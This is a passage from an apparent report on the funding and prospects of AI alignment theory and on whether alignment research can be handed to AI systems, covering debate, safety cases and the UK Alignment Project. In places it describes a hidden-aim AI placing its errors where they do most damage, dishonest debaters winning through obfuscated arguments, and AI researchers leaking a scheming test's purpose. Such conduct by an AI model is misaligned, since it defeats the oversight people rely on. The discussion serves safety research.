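Real systems satisfy these conditions only approximately. This matters because one of the agenda's 2024 results showed that natural latents are not robust to tiny mixtures. A small chance that the world has a different structure can leave an agent with no natural latent, even though its predictions have hardly changed.

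The survey estimated that two people worked on natural abstractions in 2023 and one to ten in each later year. The number of works listed rose from three in 2024 to ten in 2025, but Arb Research credits only one of the ten to Wentworth and Lorell. Others came from academics who study whether neural networks converge on similar representations, and from former members of MIRI's team. More people were working on the question, but there is no sign that Wentworth's own group had grown.

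### Theorists who moved closer to real models

Simplex, founded by Adam Shai and Paul Riechers, uses computational mechanics, a branch of physics that studies what a system must keep track of to predict the future. In its best-known experiment, researchers generated sequences of symbols from a simple process with hidden states. An ideal predictor cannot see the current state, so it keeps a probability for each possible state and updates these probabilities after every symbol. When each possible set of probabilities is plotted as a point, the points form a fractal. The researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next symbol, and found the same fractal in its internal activity.

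Simplex's researchers used theory to work out in advance what to look for inside a network, which little work in agent foundations has managed. The 2024 reviewers found $74,000 in funding for Simplex, from SFF. A year later they grouped it with other agendas under interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. That group had 10–50 staff in total, and its funders included the Astera Institute and Coefficient Giving. Simplex probably grew, but the staff count and funder list are for the whole group.

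Shai had developed these ideas with help from PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, which brings in researchers from fields such as biology, physics and law and helps them apply their knowledge to AI safety. It too was changing course in 2024. Nora Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS and led it until June 2024, was not entirely happy with its research output after the first two years. Many theoretical projects had seemed intriguing but led nowhere, because the researchers had no way to check their progress against the world. Ammann began to rethink the strategy in summer 2023, and from the start of 2024 PIBBSS looked for theory that could make testable predictions. She favoured giving 10–15% of fellowship places to empirical machine learning, and thought that PIBBSS might lose something essential if it went above 20%.

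Lucas Teixeira, the research director, also preferred quick feedback from present-day AI systems to the older route from philosophy to mathematics to engineering. The researcher Adam Scholl objected that scientists such as Darwin, Carnot and Shannon had not obviously depended on such quick feedback, and asked whether PIBBSS would admit them today. Teixeira thought it would, and thought Carnot and Shannon had probably gained something from the industrial technology around them. PIBBSS changed course because its leaders were disappointed with the results and because of their view of how science makes progress. Short timelines would also have been a reason to change, but this discussion was not about them.

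By 2024 the reviewers described shard theory, which models an agent's values as a collection of separate influences on its behaviour, as more of an empirical agenda. They identified over $581,000 in funding for it, nearly five times the figure for Kosoy. Funding listed for Timaeus, which studies how structure forms in networks during training, rose from $145,000 in the 2023 edition to $700,050 in the 2024 edition.

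### After MIRI's team

MIRI's former researchers did not get the institutional home that their supporters wanted. One supporter set up AFFINE, the Agent Foundations Field Network, which applied to SFF on behalf of several of the researchers. AFFINE received relatively small amounts, and they mostly went back to seeking funding separately.

The 2025 edition lists new work by Abram Demski, Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat, and gives Demski's tiling agents its own entry, with four works and one to ten staff. Demski also reported that, after a decade in which research partners had tended to drift apart, conversations with Garrabrant and other colleagues had become more concrete and had started to converge on shared ideas, a change that paper counts would miss. If that lasts, it is the kind of progress Soares hoped for from deconfusion, and it came after the institution had given up on the team.

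Dovetail, a small group led by Alex Altair, tries to define ideas such as "agent" and "structure" mathematically. It averaged two full-time staff in 2024 on $60,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which makes many small grants to individuals, and by late 2025 it had run a fellowship. Theorists also gained a regular meeting place in the ILIAD conferences, held in Berkeley in 2024 and 2025, which covered agent foundations, singular learning theory, computational mechanics and other mathematical approaches to alignment. ILIAD's survival shows that researchers want to attend, but not that anyone will employ them, since a conference needs money for a week rather than salaries for years.

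### Agendas that disappeared from the survey

Tamsin Leake's organisation, Orthogonal, worked on an ambitious idea called question-answer counterfactual intervals. An AI would receive a goal written entirely in mathematics. The goal would refer to the answer a researcher would have written at a certain time if asked a different question. The AI could work out such answers to learn what people want, so nobody would have to list human values first. The 2023 edition listed more than $438,000 in resources and about three staff for Orthogonal. The 2024 edition listed $55,000 for 2023 and 2024, and the 2025 edition has no entry for the idea. If both amounts are right, most of the $438,000 was older money or money the second count missed.

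Other small agendas disappeared between editions. A group that had studied general properties of goal-directed reasoning, with at least $269,200 in funding, published a postmortem in 2023. Two researchers had $60,300 from the grant platform Manifund to define mathematically what it means for an AI to disempower people. Another agenda had $33,200 to study how to stop an AI from manipulating the world to make its predictions come true. A project on "boundaries" (the causal separation between an agent and its surroundings) shrank from one full-time researcher to the equivalent of half of one, then lost its entry.

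None of these appears in the survey's lists of inactive work. The 2024 list includes MIRI's team, but the 2025 list includes no theoretical agendas, so anyone who relied on it would conclude that theory had a year without losses. An agenda that consists of one person on a one-year grant can end without any announcement when the grant runs out or the researcher takes a job.

In the table, "no entry" means the agenda had no heading of its own that year. The two earlier editions counted money differently, so amounts from 2023 and from 2023–24 may overlap.

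| Agenda or group | Staff in 2023, 2024, 2025 | Money found, with dates | Status by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda (Kosoy) | 2, 3, 3 | $123,000 (2023–24) | Grown slightly |
| Natural abstractions (Wentworth) | 2, 1–10, 1–10 | Amount unknown, from EA Funds (2024) | Steady |
| Simplex | no entry, 1–10, no entry | $74,000, SFF (2023–24) | Unknown, probably grown |
| PIBBSS | no entry | $25,000, one donor through Manifund (2024) | Size unknown, more empirical |
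| AFFINE | no entry | Small amounts, SFF (after June 2024) | Unknown |
| Dovetail | no entry, 2, no entry | $60,000, LTFF (2023–24) | Steady |
| ILIAD conferences | not applicable | Unknown | Steady |
| Shard theory | 4, 1–10, no entry | Over $581,458 (2023–24) | Became empirical |
| Orthogonal | 3, 1–10, no entry | Over $438,000 (2023), $55,000 (2023–24), SFF | Unknown, probably stopped |
| Boundaries | 1, 0.5, no entry | Under $100,000 (2023) | Shrunk, then unknown |
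| Goal-directed reasoning | 2, no entry, no entry | $269,200 (2023) | Stopped |
| Disempowerment | 2, no entry, no entry | $60,300, Manifund (2023) | Unknown |
| Self-fulfilling predictions | 1, no entry, no entry | $33,200, Manifund (2023) | Unknown |

By the survey's estimate, the whole field grows by about 20% a year, so an agenda that stayed the same size from 2023 to 2025 lost almost a third of its share of the field. Kosoy's agenda roughly kept pace with the field by adding one person.

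### Were large funders moving away?

Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, gave PIBBSS $25,000 in 2024. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, he wrote that large AI safety funders had been moving away from agent foundations and interpretability, towards applied research and towards basic research useful for governance, such as tests of what models can do.

The public figures support Kidd's claim that large funders were giving little to agent foundations, but they don't clearly support the claimed trend. The 2024 reviewers found $238,000 in total for Kosoy, Orthogonal and Dovetail. They found $6.4 million, about 27 times as much, for research on AI control, which looks for ways to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. The control agenda had nine people and was funded by Open Philanthropy and SFF. The 2024 edition does not list Open Philanthropy as a funder of Kosoy, Orthogonal, Dovetail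 or natural abstractions, but the 2023 edition did not name it as a direct funder of any theoretical agenda either. Its one very large commitment to the subject had been to MIRI, with the biggest grant in 2020. If Open Philanthropy did withdraw from agent foundations, it probably did so mostly before 2023, and by 2025, under its new name, it was among Kosoy's funders.

The claim about interpretability is harder to reconcile with the survey. In 2023, the reviewers estimated that about 80 people worked on the most ambitious kind, which tries to reverse-engineer whole networks. In 2025, they estimated that 100–200 people worked on reverse engineering, and they still named Coefficient Giving among the funders of several kinds of interpretability. But AI companies employ many of these researchers, so philanthropists could have cut back without the total falling.

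Kidd's reasoning resembled a deliberate hedge. Kidd thought that some of the research PIBBSS supports had a low chance of paying off, but might be critical if alignment turned out to be unusually hard or if AGI arrived later than Kidd expected. MATS and the AI companies already covered other scenarios, so this work was more neglected. Kidd set the grant at the minimum the project had asked for, to give other donors time to consider it, and noted that PIBBSS already had a large budget and would probably have managed without the gift.

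### Losses with other causes

The 2024 list of inactive groups includes both MIRI's team and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at the University of Oxford in 2005. FHI did early work on the long-term risks of AI, and it closed on 16 April 2024, about two months before MIRI's team left. Its closure followed a long administrative conflict with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which it was part of, and had nothing to do with timelines. The faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and in late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Because FHI could not raise money in its last few years, its decline doesn't show what donors wanted to fund.

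Two other entries on the list did not reflect a loss of theoretical work. David Krueger's laboratory at Cambridge appears because he had moved to Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, where the 2024 reviewers listed the laboratory as active. The Alignment of Complex Systems group, led by Jan Kulveit, had stopped an empirical project on how language models interact, which had four people and about $300,000 in 2023. The group continued its theoretical work on how agents can consist of smaller agents.

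## The 2025 argument that short timelines leave slow research worth doing

By 2025, on many forecasts, powerful AI would arrive long before groups like Kosoy's finished their work, which gave funders a simple reason to turn them down. Vladimir Nesov answered this reasoning in a three-paragraph post on 9 April 2025. Nesov accepted that some research would take people decades to make practical, but argued that it could still deserve priority.

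The argument assumes that AI systems will continue human lines of research, either as assistants shortly before takeoff or as researchers themselves during it. Nesov adds that people can direct these systems well only in research that people already partly understand. If they have an unfinished theory of decision-making, they can ask an AI to develop the next part, and they don't have to rely as heavily on the AI's own judgement about what to study. Partial progress now would therefore be valuable even on a problem that people could never finish in time. Nesov thinks this applies especially to agent foundations and decision theory, since interpretability and AI control may well be useful soon anyway.

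Nesov points out that this argument doesn't depend on giving long timelines much probability. It would still apply for someone certain that takeoff was two years away, whereas a hedge is useful only if there turns out to be enough time. As timelines shorten, a hedger would cut slow work, but someone persuaded by Nesov would try to make as much partial progress as possible in the years or months that remain.

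### What a handover would be worth

The sixfold loss in the earlier example assumed that a fifteen-year programme was worth V if it finished in time and nothing otherwise. Now suppose that AI researchers can take over an unfinished programme, and that a share s of its value survives the handover. If p is the chance of having fifteen years, the expected value becomes

pV + (1 − p)sV

With s at 20%, this is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68 of V when p is 60%, and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 of V when p is 10%. The programme loses value about 2.4-fold instead of sixfold. Other shares give other answers:

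| Share surviving the handover | Value at p = 60% | Value at p = 10% | Fall in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60V | 0.10V | 6-fold |
| 5% | 0.62V | 0.145V | 4.3-fold |
| 10% | 0.64V | 0.19V | 3.4-fold |
| 20% | 0.68V | 0.28V | 2.4-fold |
| 50% | 0.80V | 0.55V | 1.5-fold |
| 100% | V | V | none |

Even if only a small share of the research survives the handover, it makes a large difference. In the title of his post, Nesov claims that short timelines leave the value of such research untouched, but that is true only if all of it survives. In the text, he makes the weaker claim that it is reasonable to keep such work among one's priorities.

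Shorter timelines also change the main reason for funding the programme. At a 20% share, the handover accounts for 0.08 of the original 0.68, or about an eighth. After timelines shorten, it accounts for 0.18 of the remaining 0.28, or nearly two-thirds. A funder who continues is mostly paying for something to hand over, and should choose projects on that basis.

The share must count only what today's research adds. If an AI could reconstruct in a week what a team had worked out over five years, the team's work would save it only a week, however good the theory was. A reader of Nesov's post, avturchin, compared such work to research on ageing, where decades of measurements would give a future AI data it could not collect quickly. The comparison overstates the case for theory, because an AI that thinks faster can redo mathematics faster but can't make people age faster.

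One way to estimate s is to multiply the chance that AI systems take up the research, the chance that they do it correctly and people can tell, and the fraction of the result that depends on earlier human work. With fairly generous figures of 50%, 50% and 80%, s is 20%. If the last figure is 20% instead, s is 5% and the programme's value falls to less than a quarter of what it was.

### Who would direct the AI researchers

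Nikola Jurkovic advised theorists to win credibility, among other things. He expected the leaders of AI companies to decide what AI researchers work on, and thought all the work on an agenda those leaders did not respect would probably be wasted. John Wentworth disagreed. He argued that no company had kept the best models to itself for long, and that outsiders could use such models on their own agendas as long as one company kept selling access. On this view, theorists need to become good at using AI, and it matters little whether a company's leaders like their research.

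Lucas Teixeira of PIBBSS replied to Wentworth that companies would still control most of the computing power. Once AI could automate research, they might use much more of that power themselves and sell less. Researchers outside the companies could then work faster than before, but alignment could still fall behind AI's growing capabilities. Wentworth doubted that computing power would limit alignment research at all, which is more plausible for mathematics than for experiments on large models.

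Thane Ruthenis suggested that companies might stop selling their strongest models, perhaps because criminals could use them for cyberattacks, or might sell them only to large, vetted customers. Ruthenis also noted that if progress accelerated, a company's 90-day lead could become as large as the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4. This concern has become more serious since METR estimated that AI progress inside Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate. An outside theorist may be able to use AI throughout takeoff but never have access to the model that could finish the theory.

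The handover may also have to happen quickly. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), published three months before Nesov's post, predicts no clear gap between the first AI that can do expert-level machine learning research on its own and the large-scale deployment of powerful agents. It favours giving AI a growing part in safety research but warns against waiting for an AI scientist to solve everything. If this is right, theorists should start handing over what they can now, while the systems are still unreliable.

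In *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a discussion that began in March 2026, a colleague of David Lorell reported that Lorell tried to hand work to a language model about once a day. The models were most useful for finding known results. They had also greatly sped up the group's coding, and they could occasionally complete a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple. On anything new they were almost always useless, producing relevant-sounding words that made no sense together. When a reader asked about the newer Fable and Sol models, the group was still testing them and had so far seen improvement mainly in what earlier models already did fairly well. This is one small group's experience, and models have kept improving since, but the early gains were in carrying out research rather than in deciding what a theory should say.

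### Whether a little understanding helps

Wentworth had defended something close to Nesov's second premise two years earlier, in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023). The essay starts from a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink. A client who knows too little to see that the request is impossible also can't tell a good expert from a confident fraud. Wentworth expected this ignorance to be the main obstacle to handing alignment over to AI. A more expert AI would not remove it. Trial and error would not remove it either, because the client does not notice the failures.

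Nesov's argument works only if partial understanding has partial value, and Wentworth thought it usually would. Suppose someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of its plan, and interpretability tools show that the model is just predicting what text would come next. A manager who worries only about deception may find this reassuring, but one who has thought about other ways alignment can fail is more likely to realise, even without having solved alignment, that the answer is not evidence about the plan.

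A later review of Wentworth's post replied that checking an idea is easier than inventing it. If that were mostly false, the reviewer argued, even someone who had solved alignment could not persuade others of the solution. If the reviewer is right, handing research over to AI is more likely to succeed, but the case for funding theory first is weaker, because people who can recognise a good theory when an AI presents one have less need to develop their own. The reviewer thought a handover might work for a very cautious developer that moved one step at a time, but that a reckless one could ask its AI for advice and then follow a reckless plan.

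Early theory is worth more if the work has to happen in a fixed order. *A note about differential technological development* argues that the bottleneck in alignment is "serial" labour, meaning steps that researchers cannot do at the same time. A company that can run a million AI researchers side by side may still have to wait for one line of thought to develop. Each step that people complete beforehand then shortens the wait when time is scarcest. But if AI systems also think much faster than people, they will soon make up the steps people didn't complete. Another reader of Nesov's post, Mis-Understandings, concluded that when AI help is near, the most valuable things to produce are a way to verify an approach and evidence about whether it can work at all. Resolution, later the object of a $160 million bet on automated theory, followed similar reasoning, and the alignment theorist Paul Christiano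 has also argued for preparing in advance.

### The tenfold estimate and the alternatives

Charbel-Raphaël disagreed most directly, and thought that short timelines probably cut the usefulness of slow research by a factor of ten. Half a paper on decision theory was surely better for a future AI than nothing, but the gain might be small, and writing it took time away from testing existing systems or working on governance.

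Charbel-Raphaël did not show how the factor of ten was calculated, but the example above shows what it would require. If the handover is worth nothing, the chance of having fifteen years must fall from 60% to 6%. If that chance falls only to 10%, the share s must be about −5%, meaning the unfinished theory does harm. Charbel-Raphaël considered this possible, because a mistaken theory could entrench bad ideas in the AI systems that inherit it, and suggested giving those systems less but better guidance, perhaps about methods or verification. For example, an AI told to build on the definition that fails in the five-and-ten problem might produce a lot of sound mathematics on a bad foundation. But a record of why the definition fails is among the easiest things to hand over and is unlikely to mislead anyone.

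Opportunity cost is harder to answer, because research can keep much of its value and still stop being the best use of a researcher's time. Suppose an empirical project would be worth 0.4V whatever the timeline. If 20% of the slow programme's value survives the handover, the programme goes from 0.68V to 0.28V as timelines shorten, and so from the better choice to the worse one. It would remain the better choice only if at least a third of its value survived. If shorter timelines also make the empirical project more urgent, as they probably do, that share has to be higher still.

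Charbel-Raphaël also suspected motivated reasoning, since researchers who have spent years on theory will welcome a new reason to continue. Another commenter, Haiku, called the argument "cope" and thought any AI able to help would be too untrustworthy to use. A convenient argument can still be sound. Theorists can show that they mean it by following the practical advice from Jurkovic and Mis-Understandings, since that would require some sacrifice.

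### Manheim's earlier defence

David Manheim, who strongly agreed with Nesov's post, had already defended this kind of research. *A Defense of Work on Mathematical AI Safety* (2023) replied to people who, like Yudkowsky, thought timelines had become too short for agent foundations to matter. Manheim did not expect such research to make AI safe within a few years, and warned against neglecting the work needed in the coming decade. But Manheim argued that machine learning researchers were often studying problems theorists had identified years before, and that this might happen again. Asked for examples, Manheim mentioned systems that learn the wrong goal from training, a problem related to Goodhart's law (a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it). One critic objected that the early work on such problems was conceptual, not mathematical, so it did little to show that mathematics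 had helped.

Manheim also answered the worry about opportunity cost by arguing that language model safety no longer needed every available dollar, and that people suited to mathematical research were not equally suited to machine learning. The funding figures for 2023 and 2024 support the first point, because moving all the identified funding for Kosoy, Orthogonal and Dovetail into AI control would have raised that field's funding by less than 4%. The second point holds for some people more than others, and the theorists who moved to work closer to real models show that at least some can switch.

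More of Manheim's case rests on having time. Timelines might be long, and a complete technical solution is urgent only if policy fails to slow AI down. Even if AGI came soon, superintelligence would be a separate problem, and policy, limited deployment and human oversight might be enough for a decade or two before anyone had to solve it. In the example, this changes p rather than s. If the chance of having fifteen years before superintelligence is 30%, a programme with a 20% handover share is worth 0.44V, only about a 1.5-fold fall from 0.68V.

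That makes Manheim's defence much closer to a hedge than Nesov's argument. Asked in 2023 whether language models might speed up theoretical work, Manheim expected them to speed up capabilities research just as much, which would be a net loss for safety. By 2025 Manheim was endorsing an argument that depends on AI help with theory, but gave the same reason as before, that there could still be a long wait between an early form of AGI and superintelligence. A funder can accept both arguments, though forecasts of a very fast takeoff weaken Manheim's more directly.

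### Research that nobody can easily check

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, published in the same month as Nesov's post, divided research by how people can judge it. They can judge some work by a number, such as how often a model cheats. Most science is less clear-cut, but people can still check it with experiments and mathematical proof. In "conceptual research", they can only think about a result and argue over it. Relativity changed physicists' concepts, but it is not conceptual in this sense because they could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

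The work that Nesov most wants to hand over is largely conceptual. Carlsmith's examples of conceptual work include attempts to formalise agency and MIRI's paper on logical induction. Anyone with the training can check that paper's proofs, but no proof can establish that "no efficient trader exploits it" is the right definition of good reasoning, and no experiment available when the paper appeared could either. AI may therefore come to reliably produce theorems in agent foundations while people still can't tell whether its definitions are any good.

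Carlsmith proposes automating the checkable research first. The goal is an AI that can safely do all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, which Carlsmith calls an "alignment MVP". Large numbers of automated experiments would help by testing ways to judge conceptual work. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether a debate between AI systems helps people find them. They could also keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could use the model to reproduce them.

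Carlsmith was cautiously optimistic that people could build such an AI without major conceptual advances, but assumed that getting from there to safe superintelligence would require them. This offers only limited support for theory today, since most of the conceptual work could wait for the AI that does it well. Carlsmith's point about data is a stronger reason to start early. Examples of good work and feedback from experts both help in getting good research out of an AI, and alignment is a young field with few of either. Nesov likewise described current human research as data for aligning the early AI-driven research. If a small theoretical field closes down, it loses the experts who could give feedback as well as its unfinished papers.

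A reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* objected that ordinary science also depends on conceptual progress. The reader had found very different figures for how long neurotransmitters take to be reabsorbed, and measurements alone would not explain the differences. If the objection is right, the experiments Carlsmith wants to automate first involve some of the same difficulty as conceptual work. In the same discussion, Carlsmith agreed that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research, and so thought it very important to be able to slow AI development.

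The early results fit Carlsmith's division. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports success on ten problems that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. The comparison group was 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and a paper on the relevant failure. The study warns that its results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, a description that fits agent foundations.

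*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains how a handover could go wrong even if the AI systems have no hidden aims. It focuses on tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Training an AI to win reviewers' approval on such tasks removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Some of the remaining errors may be unlike any a human colleague would make. For instance, an AI might give a test for scheming a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

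Even sound papers can together support a false conclusion. Suppose ten papers each support the claim that a new AI is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If those chances are independent, the probability that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. If the 20% is instead the chance that an assumption shared by all ten is false, the probability is 20%. Automated researchers with the same training are especially likely to share assumptions, and Bowkis and colleagues add that the volume of their work would make the connections harder to spot. In most sciences later experiments expose such mistakes, but here the first clear sign could be the behaviour of a dangerous AI already in use.

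Applied to Nesov's argument, this makes it less likely that AI systems will continue a theory correctly and that people will be able to tell whether they have. It also strengthens the case for having human experts who know the theory well enough to question the AI systems' work. Bowkis and colleagues discuss two remedies. Developers could train AI on easier tasks and rely on the skill carrying over to harder ones, or they could use scalable oversight, such as debate, to break a hard judgement into easier parts. Relying on the first remedy requires predicting how training generalises, and the research that Bowkis and colleagues propose for this includes learning theory. People may therefore need some slow theory before a handover, to help them decide how far to trust the AI systems that would take over the rest.

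## Government and university money for alignment theory from 2025

Bowkis and colleagues work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. By the time they published their warning, AISI was already paying academics for some of the theory they wanted. It launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with an initial £15 million to fund research on making advanced AI systems do what people intend. The project's partners, listed in the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2025), included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and ARIA. Amazon Web Services added up to £5 million in cloud computing credits.

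The UK alignment project's initial £15 million, worth about $20 million, was a lot of money for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy had given about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined in February 2026 and brought the total to £27 million. MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*, a profile of the person who led the fund's strategy and operations, puts the total at £30 million.

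### Dividing alignment into problems for outsiders

UK AISI's alignment team had explained in May 2025 why it wanted to fund people who had never worked on alignment. It planned to take a proposed method, sketch a "safety case" for it (a structured argument that a system is safe), and look for gaps. Many of the gaps could become well-defined problems in established subjects such as theoretical computer science. The team thought researchers could work on most of these problems without waiting for one another or understanding the whole argument. It estimated that the existing problems could occupy ten times as many theorists as were then working on alignment.

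Soares had expected deconfusion to be partly serial, which counts against funding it when timelines are short. If the work can be done in parallel instead, hiring more people speeds it up, and a funder with short timelines should spend sooner.

The team's main example was debate, in which developers would train an AI in an arguing game designed so that honest, accurate answers win. A safety case for debate has to show that training taught the system to play well, that the game rewards correct answers, that the system will behave similarly after release, and that being correct most of the time is safe enough.

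Complexity theorists, who study how much computation a problem requires, can help design the debate game. One known flaw is the "obfuscated arguments" problem, in which a dishonest debater can quickly build an argument that an honest one would need exponentially longer to refute. If the dishonest debater needs n² steps and the honest one needs 2ⁿ, then at n = 50 the honest debater needs about a quadrillion steps to refute an argument built in 2,500, so in practice the dishonest debater wins.

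Learning theorists can help show what training achieves. UK AISI's team hoped for "asymptotic guarantees", proofs that a training process will meet a specification if it has enough data, time and network capacity. Such proofs usually establish a success rate of 1 − ε, where ε is the small share of failures. If ε is one in a thousand, an AI that answers a million questions gets about a thousand wrong. Random errors would mostly be harmless, but a capable AI with hidden aims could save its errors for the questions where they do the most damage. AISI also asked game theorists and economists whether debate still leads to honest answers under other models of how agents with limited reasoning power behave.

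The team chose these guarantees as a compromise between tests on today's models, which might give too little assurance, and full formal verification, which might be too hard. It admitted that it was still far from building a safety case on them.

One reader of the plan did not expect debate to work but thought many of the smaller problems were worth solving anyway. The reader worried most that some of them, such as systematic human error, could grow as large as alignment itself and then be too hard to define in advance. In reply, a team member suggested assuming only that people answer some small, unknown share of questions wrongly, and designing a debate that reports uncertainty whenever those errors could change the result. This makes the problem smaller but still relies on a big assumption about people.

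### Who received the awards

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026) reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in thirteen applications. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and the average was £450,000 if the whole £27 million went to these projects.

AISI did not announce what share went to theory. Even a quarter would be about £6.75 million ($9 million), nearly 40 times the $238,000 in funding that Arb Research's reviewers found for Kosoy, Orthogonal and Dovetail in 2023 and 2024. Perhaps little of it reached agent foundations, because AISI was recruiting mainly from established academic subjects, although it is one of Kosoy's funders.

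AISI highlighted three projects to show the range. The most theoretical is by the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who are using mechanism design, the study of how rules and incentives shape behaviour, to ask how people should set the rules around a deployed AI. They are also studying what an AI should remember, since developers can make it forget things, which an employer can't do with a person.

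At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method called Energy Conserving Descent. Ordinary training finds a good solution, but nobody can predict which one. The new method's solutions should follow a known probability distribution, and the researchers want to see whether this can help steer training away from misaligned solutions. MIRI's attempt to replace gradient descent had a similar aim, but Silverstein and Ganguli already have a specific algorithm, which they plan to try at a meaningful scale.

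The third award went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, who also advises the fund. LawZero is building "Scientist AI", a project closer to engineering than to theory. One component proposes hypotheses, and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them.

### How grants fix decisions in advance

Academic grants take longer to award than grants one person can approve, such as the $25,000 that Ryan Kidd could decide alone to give PIBBSS. Applicants to UK AISI's Alignment Project first sent a short proposal, and those on the shortlist then spent about a month improving it with a "research sponsor" from AISI. An independent panel assessed the result, and the university had to sign a contract. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* gave 19 November 2025, sixteen weeks after the launch, as the planned date for decisions. AISI announced the awards on 20 February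 2026, 29 weeks after the launch, which is slightly longer than the 28 weeks in which AI's time horizon doubles on METR's long-run trend.

Forecasts changed during those months too. The last row of the table subtracts the AI Futures Project's year-and-a-half revision from its January medians.

| Date | Alignment Project | Median for AGI (Kokotajlo, Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | Researchers apply | end of 2029, 2033 |
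| November 2025 | Planned decisions | 2030, 2035 |
| January–February 2026 | Awards announced | December 2030, January 2035 |
| April 2026 | First months of funding | about mid-2029, mid-2033 |

The delay mattered little, because forecast timelines lengthened and then shortened again, ending close to where they had been when the researchers applied. The bigger change came in November 2026, when Lifland and colleagues began to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. A two-year project that started after the February announcement would still have had more than a year to run, so if it continued into 2028, that would show only that AISI had signed a contract.

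UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends 6 to 24 months for most projects and only 4 to 6 months for those that AISI pays for directly. Contracts this short do little to explain why research would stay funded for more than two years. AISI pays monthly in arrears as researchers report on their milestones, and the funders can withdraw or ask for some money back if a project cannot be completed. Some applicants objected that they could not hire anyone in the two weeks between signing and starting, and AISI let them build recruitment into their timetables.

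Doctoral training commits people for longer. AISI would pay students for work on a project but not for a full four-year PhD. A student who began one in October 2026 would finish in autumn 2030, and Kokotajlo had just given a 90% chance of an automated coder by April 2030. Universities normally let admitted students finish, even if forecasts change.

Grants to professors are also easier to end. If Bergemann's grant ends, he can go back to other economics, whereas MIRI's researchers lost their jobs and their institution at the same time. A funder like AISI therefore has less reason to renew a grant just to keep a team together, though it also has less claim on the expertise it paid for.

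### What the backers said about timing

The fund's backers mostly spoke of urgency without giving dates. At the launch, AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, said that progress on alignment was "not happening fast enough relative to the rapid pace of AI development". Nora Ammann, who had moved from PIBBSS to ARIA, spoke of challenges that would "define the next decade of AI adoption", which suggests a longer horizon. AISI told applicants who asked that it favoured neither immediate nor long-term results. It also had no preference between theory and experiment.

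Other reasons did not depend on how soon AGI might arrive. UK AISI said it had deliberately chosen areas that the AI safety community "currently underrates". Two of its advisers, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, argued on its website for provable guarantees. Goldwasser said that AI is an attractive target for attack, and Lincoln said that a solution must hold up under optimisation pressure.

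OpenAI came closest to describing a hedge. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* (2026), it explained its $7.5 million grant partly as support for research that would matter "even if today's dominant methods turn out not to scale" as expected. It wanted outsiders to do "uncorrelated work" that would not fail for the same reasons as its own. This hedges against current methods failing, and partly against long timelines, since AGI would probably arrive later if those methods stalled. But OpenAI gave no probability for that case and did not say how it had chosen the amount. It also wrote that AI "may advance very quickly". It left the choice of projects to AISI, so its money paid for experiments as well as theory.

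### The second round

The UK government said in February 2026, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, that a second round would open that summer. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* still gave the same date in March. By August, UK AISI was saying in *The Alignment Project* that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants.

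AISI did not give a reason there, but the most likely one is that the people who ran the fund had gone. Irving, Holness-Tofts and other members of the alignment team left in 2026 to found Resolution. The first round required a research sponsor for each of 101 shortlisted proposals and monthly calls with many of the winners, so a smaller team would have struggled to repeat it.

In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), Irving gave family reasons for leaving and planned to start a nonprofit for alignment research. Irving had come to think that independent research mattered more than it had seemed from inside an AI company. Shorter timelines might have contributed, since forecasts had moved to earlier dates in April, but Irving did not give them as the reason. The British government's largest commitment to alignment theory outside ARIA seems to have depended on a few people, and it lapsed when they moved,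 although they still believed in the work.

### The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence

In August 2026 Goldwasser founded an independent nonprofit for such research, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Her co-founders were Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a fellow cryptographer, and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's Safety Systems team to start it. RESI takes donations through the website Every.org, where its page carries the logo of the Edward Charles Foundation, which suggests that the foundation is its fiscal sponsor.

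RESI takes modern cryptography as its model. RESI's *Institute for Responsible Superintelligence* describes how people once invented codes and patched them when they were broken, until researchers defined security exactly and built tools that met the definition under stated mathematical assumptions. Testing can find failures but can't rule out a whole class of them.

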